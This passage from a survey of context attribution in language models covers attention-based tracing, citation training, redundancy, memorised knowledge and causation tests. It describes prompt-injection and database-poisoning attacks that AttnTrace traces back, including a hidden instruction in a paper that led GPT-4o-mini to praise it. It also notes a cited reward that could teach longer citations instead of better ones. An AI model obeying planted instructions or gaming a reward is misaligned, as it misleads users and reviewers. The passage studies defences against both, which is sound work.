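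The AttnTrace method reduces this sharing by subsampling. It keeps a random 40% of the texts, feeds the model the original output again, and records the attention to each text. It does this 30 times and averages the results. If five copies divide the attention equally, each gets a share of 0.2 in the full context. In a subsample, a copy that is kept appears with only 1.6 others on average, and its expected share rises to about 0.46. The larger share makes the copy easier to distinguish from an irrelevant text.

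The second problem is that attention within a text tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, while the weights on the rest are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest attention weights in each text. Averaging between five and ten weights worked best.

The researchers compared the method with others on the same five-text attacks that Wang and colleagues had used for TracLLM. The table gives precision on planted instructions (MuSiQue) and on false texts in a database (the other two datasets), with Llama-3.1-8B as the model.

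| Method | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Seconds on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 192 |
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 22 |

The comparison does not include AttriBoT, but the first row shows roughly how an accurate imitation of leave-one-out would perform. AT2 outperformed average attention on planted instructions but did worse on false texts. The researchers suggest that the important heads may differ between tasks, and that the spreading of attention also hurts AT2.

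AttnTrace also found texts that work only together. With two such texts, its recall was 0.98 for planted instructions and 0.99 for false information, while TracLLM's was 0.98 and 0.91. AttnTrace took less than a tenth of the time. It does not approximate any of the deletion scores. Attention can be high on each of two required texts and also on each of two duplicates, so the method lists the likely members of T* without showing whether they are required together or duplicate each other.

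The deletion test is more convincing, because high attention does not prove that a text changed the output. With three planted instructions on MuSiQue, deleting the five texts that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. The approach also worked on models whose attention weights are hidden, when the researchers gave the output to Llama-3.1-8B and used its attention instead. For answers by GPT-5, this found 92% of the planted texts, and deleting the top five texts cut the success rate from 60% to zero.

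In another example, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word paper containing a hidden instruction to praise it, and strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to give its highest score to the segment with the instruction.

### Asking the model for citations

An even simpler method is to ask the model to cite its sources as it writes. This requires no access to the model's internals and adds only a few tokens to the output. The usual tests check whether the cited text supports the statement, so they measure corroborative attribution. If two passages are duplicates, a model passes such a test whether it cites one or both.

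*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several models on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries based on long documents. GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences fully support each statement (recall) and whether each citation is relevant (precision). The F1 score combines the two on a scale of 0 to 100. Prompted with one example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7, Llama-3.1-70B scored 40.4 and GPT-4o scored 65.6. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

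ContextCite with 256 ablations scored 68.9 using the same Llama-3.1-8B. The small model's answers evidently depended on suitable sentences far more often than the model cited such sentences when prompted.

The planted-text results show a similar gap. Llama-3.1-8B's own citations had a precision of 0.74 on false texts from Natural Questions but only 0.22 on planted instructions in MuSiQue, possibly because an instruction to give an answer is not evidence for that answer, so a model that cites supporting text is unlikely to cite the instruction. Text in the context can also distort a model's own citations.

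### Training citations with deletions

*SelfCite* uses deletions to train a model to cite better. Let E be the set of sentences that the model cites for a statement r, and C the full context. The method calculates two quantities, here with the question and the preceding output left out of the notation:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The drop measures whether the statement needs the cited sentences, and the hold measures whether they are enough by themselves. The reward is the sum of the two, in which log p(r | C) cancels:

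reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward applies to the cited set as a whole, which avoids the main weakness of leave-one-out. We can see this by replacing the log-probabilities with idealised values of 0 and 1 and assuming that T* has at least two members.

| Members of T* cited | Drop, hold and reward in a unanimity game | Drop, hold and reward in an existence game |
|---|---|---|
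| None | 0, −1, −1 | 0, −1, −1 |
| Some but not all | 1, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| All | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

In both games, the reward is highest when the model cites every member of T*. The drop alone would give a score of zero whether the model cited one of several duplicates or something irrelevant. But the reward, like any test of T* as a whole, does not distinguish the two games.

The idealised reward also has no penalty for citing irrelevant sentences along with T*. In practice, Chuang and colleagues found that the citations with the highest rewards tended to be slightly longer, so a model trained on them could learn to write longer citations instead of better ones. They excluded most candidates with more than 384 tokens of cited text, and added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data so that length no longer predicted which citation was better. Without this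 balancing, the F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

They used the reward in two ways. The first samples ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward, which still requires deletions for every answer. The second uses 2,000 documents with questions to train the model to prefer the highest-reward citations over its original ones. For LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite, sampling raised the average F1 score on the benchmark from 73.8 to 77.5, training raised it to 77.9, and combining the two raised it to 79.1.

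After training, the model can cite without running any deletions. Its answers were about as accurate as before. Since the reward measures dependence and the benchmark measures support, the improvement also suggests that dependence and support often coincide in these tasks. It doesn't establish that the text in each new citation caused the model's output.

*REFACT* (2026) trains models to cite facts while reasoning, and one of its rewards checks whether the cited content is enough to answer the question. Adding this reward gave the best average results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The reward tests only sufficiency, so in an existence game, citing one copy would earn it and citing the others would not increase it.

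### What triggers a citation inside the model

Even a correct citation may come from a process largely separate from the one that produced the answer. To find out what triggers citations, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is. They asked each question once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document, and told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

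They then applied activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. Their measure was the difference in logit between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. If D is this difference, the effect of a patch is

(D after patching − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document)

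A value of 1 means that the patch fully restores the tendency to cite, and 0 means that it has no effect.

No single component controlled the citations. Disrupting one attention head in the middle of the model removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. This is the pattern of a unanimity game among the model's components. Citing requires several conditions to hold at once, so it is easier to disrupt than to produce.

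One important condition for citing seems to be that the document and the question share a name. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal value at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording is the same in both runs. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on a shallow check that the document and the question mention the same thing.

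The experiment leaves some doubt about that conclusion because the irrelevant documents were similar sentences with other facts, so they probably differed from the relevant ones in both the name and the answer. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test whether a matching name is enough.

The components do affect citations, though. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions, and weakening a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents, the same 20% increase raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

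The researchers studied one fairly small model and did not trace how it produced the answers, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap. If a name match does trigger most citations, the model could cite two documents about Uganda whether its answer needed both, either one or neither.

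## How well do real models fit the idealised cases?

Some real answers depend on their sources much as the idealised games require. *RAGFlip* (2026) tested the effect of replacing a keyword search engine with one of three newer retrieval systems. In 79 cases on HotpotQA, the model had answered correctly from the old system's ten passages, but the new system left out the relevant one. Given the new passages, the model answered 76 of these cases incorrectly. The correct answers evidently depended on something in the old passages that the model could seldom supply from memory.

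The fit is worse when the context repeats a fact, when the model can already produce the answer without the context, or when one document undermines another. Experiments from 2026 measure each of these effects, along with the effects of document order and random sampling.

### Facts that appear more than once

Long documents often state the same fact in several places, such as a chart, the text beside it and the summary. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are and how they affect tests that hide part of a document. They count a region as a copy if it lies outside the evidence that a benchmark marks as correct but establishes the required fact by itself, with the same value.

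In a sample of 154 questions about long PDFs, 19.5% had a required fact that appeared more than once in the PDF. The rate was 53% for financial reports and zero for tutorial slides. The language model Claude annotated the sample, and two people who rechecked some of the questions found copies it had missed, which suggests a true rate nearer 30%. In another benchmark, where each question comes with 15 retrieved passages and images, 28% of the questions had a copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence. In 46%, marked items repeated one another, so an experimenter can't assume that the marked evidence forms the T* of a unanimity game.

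The masking experiment used 157 facts, 59 with copies and 98 controls. Each main context had six pages: the page with the marked evidence, any page with a copy, and other pages chosen by keyword search. Yuan and colleagues covered text with grey boxes or, for the one model that read plain text, replaced it with a placeholder. They masked the marked evidence, the copies, both, or random lines with the same total area. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

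| Model | Answers with copies | Survived masking of marked evidence | Survived masking of evidence and copies | Controls that survived masking of marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

In a perfect existence game, the two middle columns would be 100% and 0%. The real models come fairly close. Between them, 41% to 56% of answers survived when only the marked evidence was hidden but failed when the copies were hidden too. Someone who deleted only the marked evidence would wrongly conclude that these answers did not depend on the fact. Random masks changed only 4% to 10% of answers.

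We estimate that between 8 and 14 of the text model's 25 answers, about a third to a half, fit the existence game on all three masks. Fourteen answers survived the loss of the marked evidence but not the loss of everything. Masking only the copies destroyed six answers, which rules them out, and some or all of these six may be among the 14.

Some answers don't fit the idealised cases, for different reasons. Six of the text model's answers failed without the marked evidence even though a copy remained, so a passage that is enough for a human annotator isn't always enough for a model. Nine of Qwen2.5-VL's answers still succeeded with every known copy masked. In most of these cases, the value was still visible in a picture or logo, or a long title appeared again elsewhere. These missed copies make the measured effect of redundancy too small.

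The numbers are small. The researchers also chose contexts that contained a copy, so the 41% to 56% range is not the rate for ordinary questions. Two models failed a check that the researchers set in advance, because too many control answers survived masking. Of the control answers that GPT-6.1 Sol could not give without the document, 19 survived. In 14 of these cases the fact was still somewhere in the context, and in the other five the model seemed to recall the published source.

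Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text model with 128 ablations. When a copy was present, the passage with the marked evidence scored about a third as much as it did in the controls, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage in the controls. In an idealised existence game, the linear fit gives each source a weight of 1/2 if there are two copies and 1/4 if there are three, so a third is about what we would expect. However, the individual rankings were unstable, with a correlation of only 0.46 between scores from 64 and 128 ablations.

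### Benchmarks with only one correct location

Copies also distort the benchmarks used to compare attribution methods. DocAttriBench identifies correct regions by masking parts of a page, and it filters out ambiguous cases. Of the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it kept 68% of those without copies and 37% of those with copies. Because the benchmark contains few redundant sources, a method that fails on them could still do well.

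Benchmarks that score citations against one marked location can penalise correct citations. In the benchmark with 15 candidate items, 11% of the citations counted as wrong pointed to exact copies of a marked fact. Crediting copies reversed the order of 11% of pairs among 65 competitive systems. Systems that cited many passages tended to fall in the ranking because the original scoring had rewarded them for citing every marked copy.

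EVICT, a proposed safeguard, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked evidence, EVICT would withhold 86% of the model's correct answers about facts that also appear elsewhere in the input.

One remedy is to find the copies and mask them together. Treating the copies as one source turns an existence game into a game with m = 1, where leave-one-out works. Yuan and colleagues had a model state the fact in the marked region, search the document for similar passages, and check whether each established the same fact. Masking the passages it accepted had 78% of the effect of masking every annotated copy. A simpler rule, masking every block that contained the key number or phrase, removed the answers at least as often but covered three times as much of the page. It also changed whether the model answered correctly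 in 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% for masking the accepted passages.

### Should a duplicate get any credit?

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* takes a different approach to repetition. Its method, RISE, gives a source credit only for information that the rest of the context can't supply:

RISE(i) = I(i; output | other sources) / (sum of the same quantity over all sources)

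Here I is conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning source i reduces our uncertainty about the output when we already know the other sources. If two sources are exact duplicates, both score zero because neither adds information once we know the other.

Leave-one-out gives the same result in an existence game. In a test with GPT-2 on 30 examples, RISE and leave-one-out also had identical averages and standard deviations on both reported measures.

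The paper illustrates the method with an example in which someone asks the way to a café. One person says to turn left, another repeats the advice, and a third gives different directions. According to the paper, the first person should get most of the credit for the left turn and the second almost none. The formula can't produce this result, because if the two pieces of advice are interchangeable, each makes the other redundant and neither gets any credit.

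One of the paper's formal claims has the same problem, and it contradicts the result about duplicates. The claim is that adding a redundant source leaves the scores of the original sources unchanged. But if we add an exact duplicate of a source with a positive score, the result about duplicates requires the original's score to fall to zero.

When either copy alone is enough to produce the output, a score of zero for each correctly predicts that deleting just one will change nothing. But zero is wrong as a measure of what the output depends on, because deleting both copies destroys the output. The concern behind RISE is still reasonable, since an instruction repeated five times should not necessarily count as five separate influences. Scoring the copies as a group would address that concern without giving them all zero, and the paper's appendix defines a group score that could do this.

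Repetition can also have its own effect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 67.6% of cases when the documents contained distinct evidence, and in 76.5% when they were paraphrases of a single document. This would be surprising if extra copies had no influence. For this model, copies seem to act more like votes in a game that needs k of m sources than like the interchangeable sources of an existence game.

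### Answers that the model already knows

Knowledge stored in a model's weights can completely hide a document's role. If the model gives the output without any context and dependence is monotone, v is 1 on every subset, so every marginal contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The leave-one-out score, Shapley value, Banzhaf value and all interactions are therefore zero for every source, as is the single-text score after subtracting v(∅).

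We can treat the knowledge in a model's weights as an alternative source, M, that is always present. Deletion experiments then show only part of the full pattern of dependence, as in these three examples.

| Dependence, including memory | Pattern that deletions reveal |
|---|---|
| T₁ or M | The output never changes |
| T₁ and (T₂ or M) | Unanimity game with T* = {T₁} |
| T₁ and M | Unanimity game with T* = {T₁} |

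The last two rows look the same to the experimenter. In one, the model could have taken a fact from T₂ but didn't need to. In the other, the context has no T₂, and the answer requires information that only the model's memory supplies.

How often this matters depends on the questions. Abbas and colleagues found that, without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could still produce about half of the values (220 of 425), mostly dates, in answers to questions based on Wikipedia. By contrast, *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that accuracy on MuSiQue falls almost to zero when models get no documents. In the masking experiment on long PDFs, the three smaller models answered fewer than 1% of the questions without the document, while GPT-6.1 Sol answered 8.9%.

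### Planting knowledge by fine-tuning

Researchers seldom know exactly what a model learned in training, so Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a chosen collection of cybersecurity texts. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They also built WMDP-Cyber++, a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question comes with six segments of context, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o joined the segments into one continuous document.

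Before fine-tuning, the segments seem to have been partly redundant. On Qwen3-32B, the top segment chosen by each of four attribution methods alone preserved 56% to 86% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that segment eliminated only 5% to 25% of the gain.

Trinh and colleagues combine these two shares, sufficiency and necessity, by taking the square root of their product. In the idealised games, this score is zero unless the chosen segments include all of T*, because any smaller part of T* lacks either sufficiency or necessity. A low score can therefore mean either that the method chose irrelevant segments or that it chose relevant ones but was allowed too few.

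Across methods and models, agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where random orderings average about 0.33. Scores from the three methods based on the output's probability also fell, as we would expect if the model needed the context less after fine-tuning. Scores from TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations instead, changed only slightly.

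Trinh and colleagues regard the low agreement as a failure because, in their view, a faithful method should give a segment the same role whether or not the model already knows its content. This standard seems too strict for contributive attribution. If fine-tuning makes a passage unnecessary, a method that measures dependence should give that passage a lower score. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might also change the rankings, so the planted knowledge may not explain the whole shift.

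They also tested whether the scores could reveal which segments came from the fine-tuning texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is less surprising given that the test used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the original model did not. If we measure v by whether the answer is correct, then v(∅) = 1 on all of these questions, and under monotone dependence all six segments must score zero, whatever their origin. Probabilities can still vary when the answer doesn't, but in this test they didn't help to separate the two kinds of segment.

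### Deleting a fact and replacing it

Replacing dates in the passages with false ones also let Abbas and colleagues check how well ten measures identify claims that came from memory. They report the AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory above a randomly chosen claim from the context. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Mean AUROC, six models | Range |
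|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed value when the context is removed | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Change over the whole sentence when the context is removed | 0.67 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Largest leave-one-out score | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Automatic check that a passage supports the claim | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |

ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 ablations, scored 0.51. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 on the same claims.

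The best measure in the table is a token-level contrast, which compares the model's uncertainty at the exact position of the date when the answer is fed in with and without the passages. If the model had already learned the date in training, removing the passages changes little. Averaging over the whole sentence dilutes this signal, because most other words would be easy to predict either way. In practice, a checker wouldn't know which value to examine. Scoring every number in the answer instead lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

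Even this contrast detects what the model knew, not what it used. Of the 220 values that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages, it repeated only 29 when the passages contradicted them. In the other 191 cases, it followed the passages and gave the false date. Deleting the passages would have suggested that these answers didn't depend on them, but changing the passages changed the answers.

Deleting a passage tests whether the model would still give the answer without it, while changing the passage's content tests whether the model's answer would change to match. The value function v describes only the effects of deletion, so it can't represent the dependence that replacement tests. Replacement can also miss dependence, because a model that normally relies on the passage may reject a false date as implausible.

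Replacing information in a document can also mislead if a copy of the original remains elsewhere in the context. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the body of each passage but not its title. A model could then take the original date from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have recalled it from memory. Correcting this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's measured rate of claims from memory from 18.7% to 8.2%.

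### When more documents remove an answer

Monotone dependence rules out the possibility that adding text destroys an answer. *VELD-QA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, allows a simple test of this because it compares models that read three retrieved pages with the same models reading every page. Reading every page lowered accuracy for five of nine models, by 3.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.3 for MUSE Glimmer 30B. Since the full document includes the three pages, MUSE Glimmer's net loss means that at least 13.3% of the questions went from right to wrong when it received more text.

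Newer models do better, but irrelevant pages still make them miss some answers. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.8 to 4.3 points higher with the whole document than with three retrieved pages, probably because the retrieved pages sometimes missed the evidence. The best results with all pages were still 2.3 to 4.8 points below those with only the pages that contained the evidence. By the same argument, irrelevant pages made these models miss the right answer on at least 2% of questions.

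Contradictory documents can also remove an answer. In the general setting of *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, models reversed their yes-or-no answers in 10.4% to 21.5% of cases, with the lowest rate for Qwen3-32B. Sometimes a model reports the conflict instead of giving a single answer. When Abbas and colleagues replaced dates in the passages, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers included the false date, the true date and an objection to the source. An exact-match v would count the original output as lost, although the answer still contains the original date.

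These results don't directly measure how often monotone dependence fails in attribution, where v is computed for the output that the model gave with the full context. If irrelevant pages turn a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer is the output to explain, and those pages helped to cause it. So dependence can be monotone for the wrong answer even though it isn't for the right one.

When the model gives an output with the full context, the failures occur in smaller subsets of that context. In the delayed-release example, the model gives the original date with the full context but not when the correction is removed. Measuring how common this is would require testing many subsets of the same context, which comparisons of overall accuracy don't do.

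### The order of the documents

Accuracy can also depend on where the relevant documents appear. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* reports that Ministral-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 7.69% when irrelevant documents were added but the relevant ones stayed near the beginning, and by 11.04% when the relevant ones were moved to the middle. For this model, position mattered at least as much as the presence of irrelevant text.

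Document order can affect answers even in short contexts. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models five retrieved documents, usually less than 1,000 tokens in total, and changed only their order. Answers varied substantially, even when the document containing the answer always came first and only the other four were reordered.

Since v is defined on sets, one way to allow for order is to average its value over all the orders of each subset, but this takes many more evaluations. Five documents have 32 subsets, or 326 if we count each order separately. The average also describes a typical arrangement rather than the one that produced the output. To explain that output, an investigator can keep the original order and replace each removed document with a placeholder of the same length, so that the other documents don't move. The result still applies only to that order.

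Zhang and colleagues instead tried to make the model less sensitive to document order. They ran it on different orders of the same documents, grouped the runs by the model's internal state, and trained it to prefer the correct answers it gave in some orders over the wrong ones it gave in others. This raised the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on three datasets from 45.7% to 52.3%. Part of the gain may have come from something other than reduced sensitivity to order, since the training also covered questions the model got wrong in every order.

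### Sampling and paraphrase

Random sampling makes exact match unreliable even when the context stays the same. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash 400 questions twice each, with the same prompt and documents. Although the prompt asked for concise answers, the two answers differed in wording for 74.75% of the questions, but in meaning for only 10.9%.

These figures would make single-run ablation very unreliable. If we delete a source that has no effect and generate one new answer, an exact-match test would still flag the source as influential about 75% of the time. Comparing meanings reduces this to about 11%, but we would still expect five or six false alarms in a context with 50 irrelevant sources.

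Repeated runs can separate real effects from this noise. Ning and Li compared answers based on a small collection of web pages with answers based on a larger collection that included it, and subtracted the disagreement between repeated runs:

excess disagreement = disagreement between the two conditions − average disagreement within each condition

When compared by meaning, answers disagreed 21.1% of the time between runs on different collections and 10.9% of the time between runs on the same collection, a difference of 10.2 points. For 40 of the 400 questions, the two runs on each collection agreed, but the answer changed with the collection. In one case, the model identified a ship as *The Devastator* in both runs on one collection and as *The Executor* in both runs on the other. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because many changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with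 another.

The same subtraction could correct a leave-one-out score, with the full context as one condition and the context without the source as the other. This correction needs at least two runs of each context. Two runs are enough for an average over hundreds of questions, but a reliable score for one source and one answer would take many more runs.

Using the probability of the original output avoids the sampling problem, but the result can still be misleading when the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose that with the full context a model gives its original output, "April 22, 2025", a probability of 0.6 and "22 April 2025" a probability of 0.3, and that deleting a source swaps these probabilities. The log-probability of the original output falls by 0.69, as if the source had supported the date. But the two forms have a total probability of 0.9 with or without the source,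 so the source affected only the wording.

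## Which documents count as causes, and how should credit be shared?

Even if we knew v for every subset of the sources, we would still have to decide what to call a cause. When two passages each give the release date, one can argue that both caused the answer or that neither did. A search company that pays publishers for the answer must also decide how much to pay each one. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated such cases, using fires, gunshots and elections as examples, and their tests for causation apply to context ablation with little change.

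### Tests of causation

The standard legal test is the but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. On the exact-match scale, a source passes this test if its leave-one-out score is 1. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest fire that starts after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both, as the height answer needs both passages, each is a but-for cause. If either was enough, as with the release date, neither passes the test, so the fire seems to have no cause.

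The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this result. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on a similar test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, as *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) report that most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement.

A condition passes the NESS test if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. In the release-date example, T₁ is sufficient by itself, so it is a cause, and the same is true of T₂. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) notes that Wright calls this weak necessity, as opposed to the strong necessity that the but-for test requires.

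If dependence is monotone, a source passes the NESS test exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The NESS causes in both games are therefore the members of T*. In the mixed form (T₁ and T₂) or (T₃ and T₄), all four passages are NESS causes, even though every leave-one-out and single-text score is zero.

Halpern and Judea Pearl represent a situation as variables and equations. For an output and its context, we can use one variable per source, recording whether it is present or deleted, and one for the output. Their original definition, from 2001, applies the but-for test after changing other variables. If we first delete T₂, the date depends on T₁, so T₁ is a cause, and the same argument applies to T₂. The definition also requires that the outcome stay the same under the other changes as long as the candidate cause stays in place.

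Halpern's modified definition from 2015 lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Because both passages were in the context, we can't delete T₂ to test T₁, so T₁ is not a cause by itself. The two passages together are a cause, because deleting both removes the date and deleting just one does not. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. With the variables chosen here, the causes under the modified definition are exactly the minimal breaking sets.

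| Test | Causes in the height example | Causes in the release-date example |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Each passage | None |
| NESS | Each passage | Each passage |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Each passage | Each passage |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Each passage | The two passages together |

Halpern sees an advantage in each approach. Calling the lightning and the match full causes fits ordinary speech, while the modified definition distinguishes cases where both are needed from cases where either is enough. The original definition is close to the NESS test, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of that test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition as it then stood.

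The original definition can give the wrong result when we include documents that the search step missed. Suppose the context contains one passage saying that Alice is taller than Bob and another saying that Alice is taller than Charlie. A passage comparing Bob with Charlie is in the database, but the search did not retrieve it. The original definition lets us imagine adding the missing passage and deleting the Alice–Charlie passage. The answer would then depend on the Alice–Bob passage, so that passage counts as a cause even though it contributed nothing to the actual answer. A puzzle with the same structure, about a loaded gun that nobody fired, led Halpern and Pearl to revise their definition in 2005. The revised definition requires the outcome to stay the same under any subset of the imagined changes, as well as under all of them together, which excludes the Alice–Bob passage. The modified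 definition excludes it too.

### Which copy did the model use?

In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. But if the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, the case looks just like the release-date example, and no definition can distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

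Halpern and Pearl add variables that record whose rock hits the bottle. Under the modified definition, we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, false, and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No such argument makes Billy's throw a cause.

Likewise, we can't tell from the values of v which of two passages a language model copied the date from. A comparable test would delete the first passage while keeping the activations that carry the second passage's date unchanged. Activation patching can in principle do this, but a researcher would first have to find those activations. The model may also have combined information from both passages instead of copying the date from one.

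The verdict can change with the choice of variables even when the facts are the same. Halpern adds variables to the forest fire example that record whether the fire started from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match each become a full cause, because removing either one would have changed how the fire started. Similarly, an investigator who cares only whether the model gave the date may reach a different verdict from one who also cares how the model arrived at it.

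### Degree of responsibility

All these definitions sort events into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree. The degree of responsibility of a source is

1/(1 + d)

where d is the smallest number of other changes that would make the source decisive. A source that is not a cause under the original definition has degree 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter for the winner has a degree of 1.

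In a unanimity game, every member of T* is already decisive, so d = 0 and the degree is 1. In an existence game, we must first delete the other m − 1 members, so the degree is 1/m. If the output needs any k of m sources and all m are present, we delete m − k of the others, so the degree is 1/(m − k + 1). The 11–0 election needs any 6 of 11 votes, so the formula again gives 1/6.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) shows that a component of a faulty system is a cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and that the other components in that diagnosis are the ones that must change along with it. Minimal breaking sets play the same role for documents under monotone dependence, so a source's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal breaking set that contains it. The following table, which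 we calculated from this rule, compares responsibility with the Shapley value.

| Dependence | Responsibility of T₁, T₂, T₃ | Shapley values of T₁, T₂, T₃ |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any two | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| T₁ and (T₂ or T₃) | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| T₁ or (T₂ and T₃) | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

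Responsibility separates the first three rows, which the Shapley value can't do. This is possible because responsibility doesn't satisfy efficiency, so the degrees can add up to 3 in the first row and 1 in the third. In the last row, T₁ is sufficient alone and T₂ and T₃ work only as a pair, but all three have responsibility 1/2. The Shapley value gives T₁ four times as much as each of the others. The two scores together distinguish all five rows.

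Responsibility is also fragile in practice because it depends on finding every copy of a fact. A source with an undiscovered duplicate never becomes decisive. If the model can give the output from memory, no source becomes decisive, and under monotone dependence every degree of responsibility is 0. Bertossi notes that computing responsibility for a classifier is intractable even when all its inputs are yes-or-no values.

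Another objection is that the smallest set of changes may be unlikely. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, compare someone who drops a match beside a fuel pump with someone who drops it 60 metres away, where it sets light to a passing squirrel that runs to the pump. They consider the second person less responsible, although both matches caused a fire. Their score is an average over many choices of which variables to hold fixed, with weights that the analyst sets, rather than a test of whether any choice reveals a dependence. They prove that under certain conditions the score is positive exactly when the candidate is a cause in Halpern's sense.

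If we weight every subset of the other sources equally, averaging gives a source's Banzhaf value, which is the share of subsets in which that source is decisive. This value can't distinguish the two games. We need unequal weights to tell them apart, as in the earlier score with p = 0.8.

### Responsibility among AI agents

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply these degrees to messages between AI agents whose joint work ends in an accident or a wrong result. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier ones it acted on. The system first discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome, which deals with cases like Billy's throw. It then finds the minimal causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition and gives each one the grade

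1/(number of messages in the cause + number of variables held fixed)

An agent's responsibility is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. Two commands that were each enough to cause an accident get a grade of 1/2 each, but grades need not add up to 1. Before reporting a cause, Audita reruns the system without it to check that the risk of the outcome falls. For exact results, it reruns the system one run at a time, because Du and Chen report that batching can change the outputs even in software meant to prevent this.

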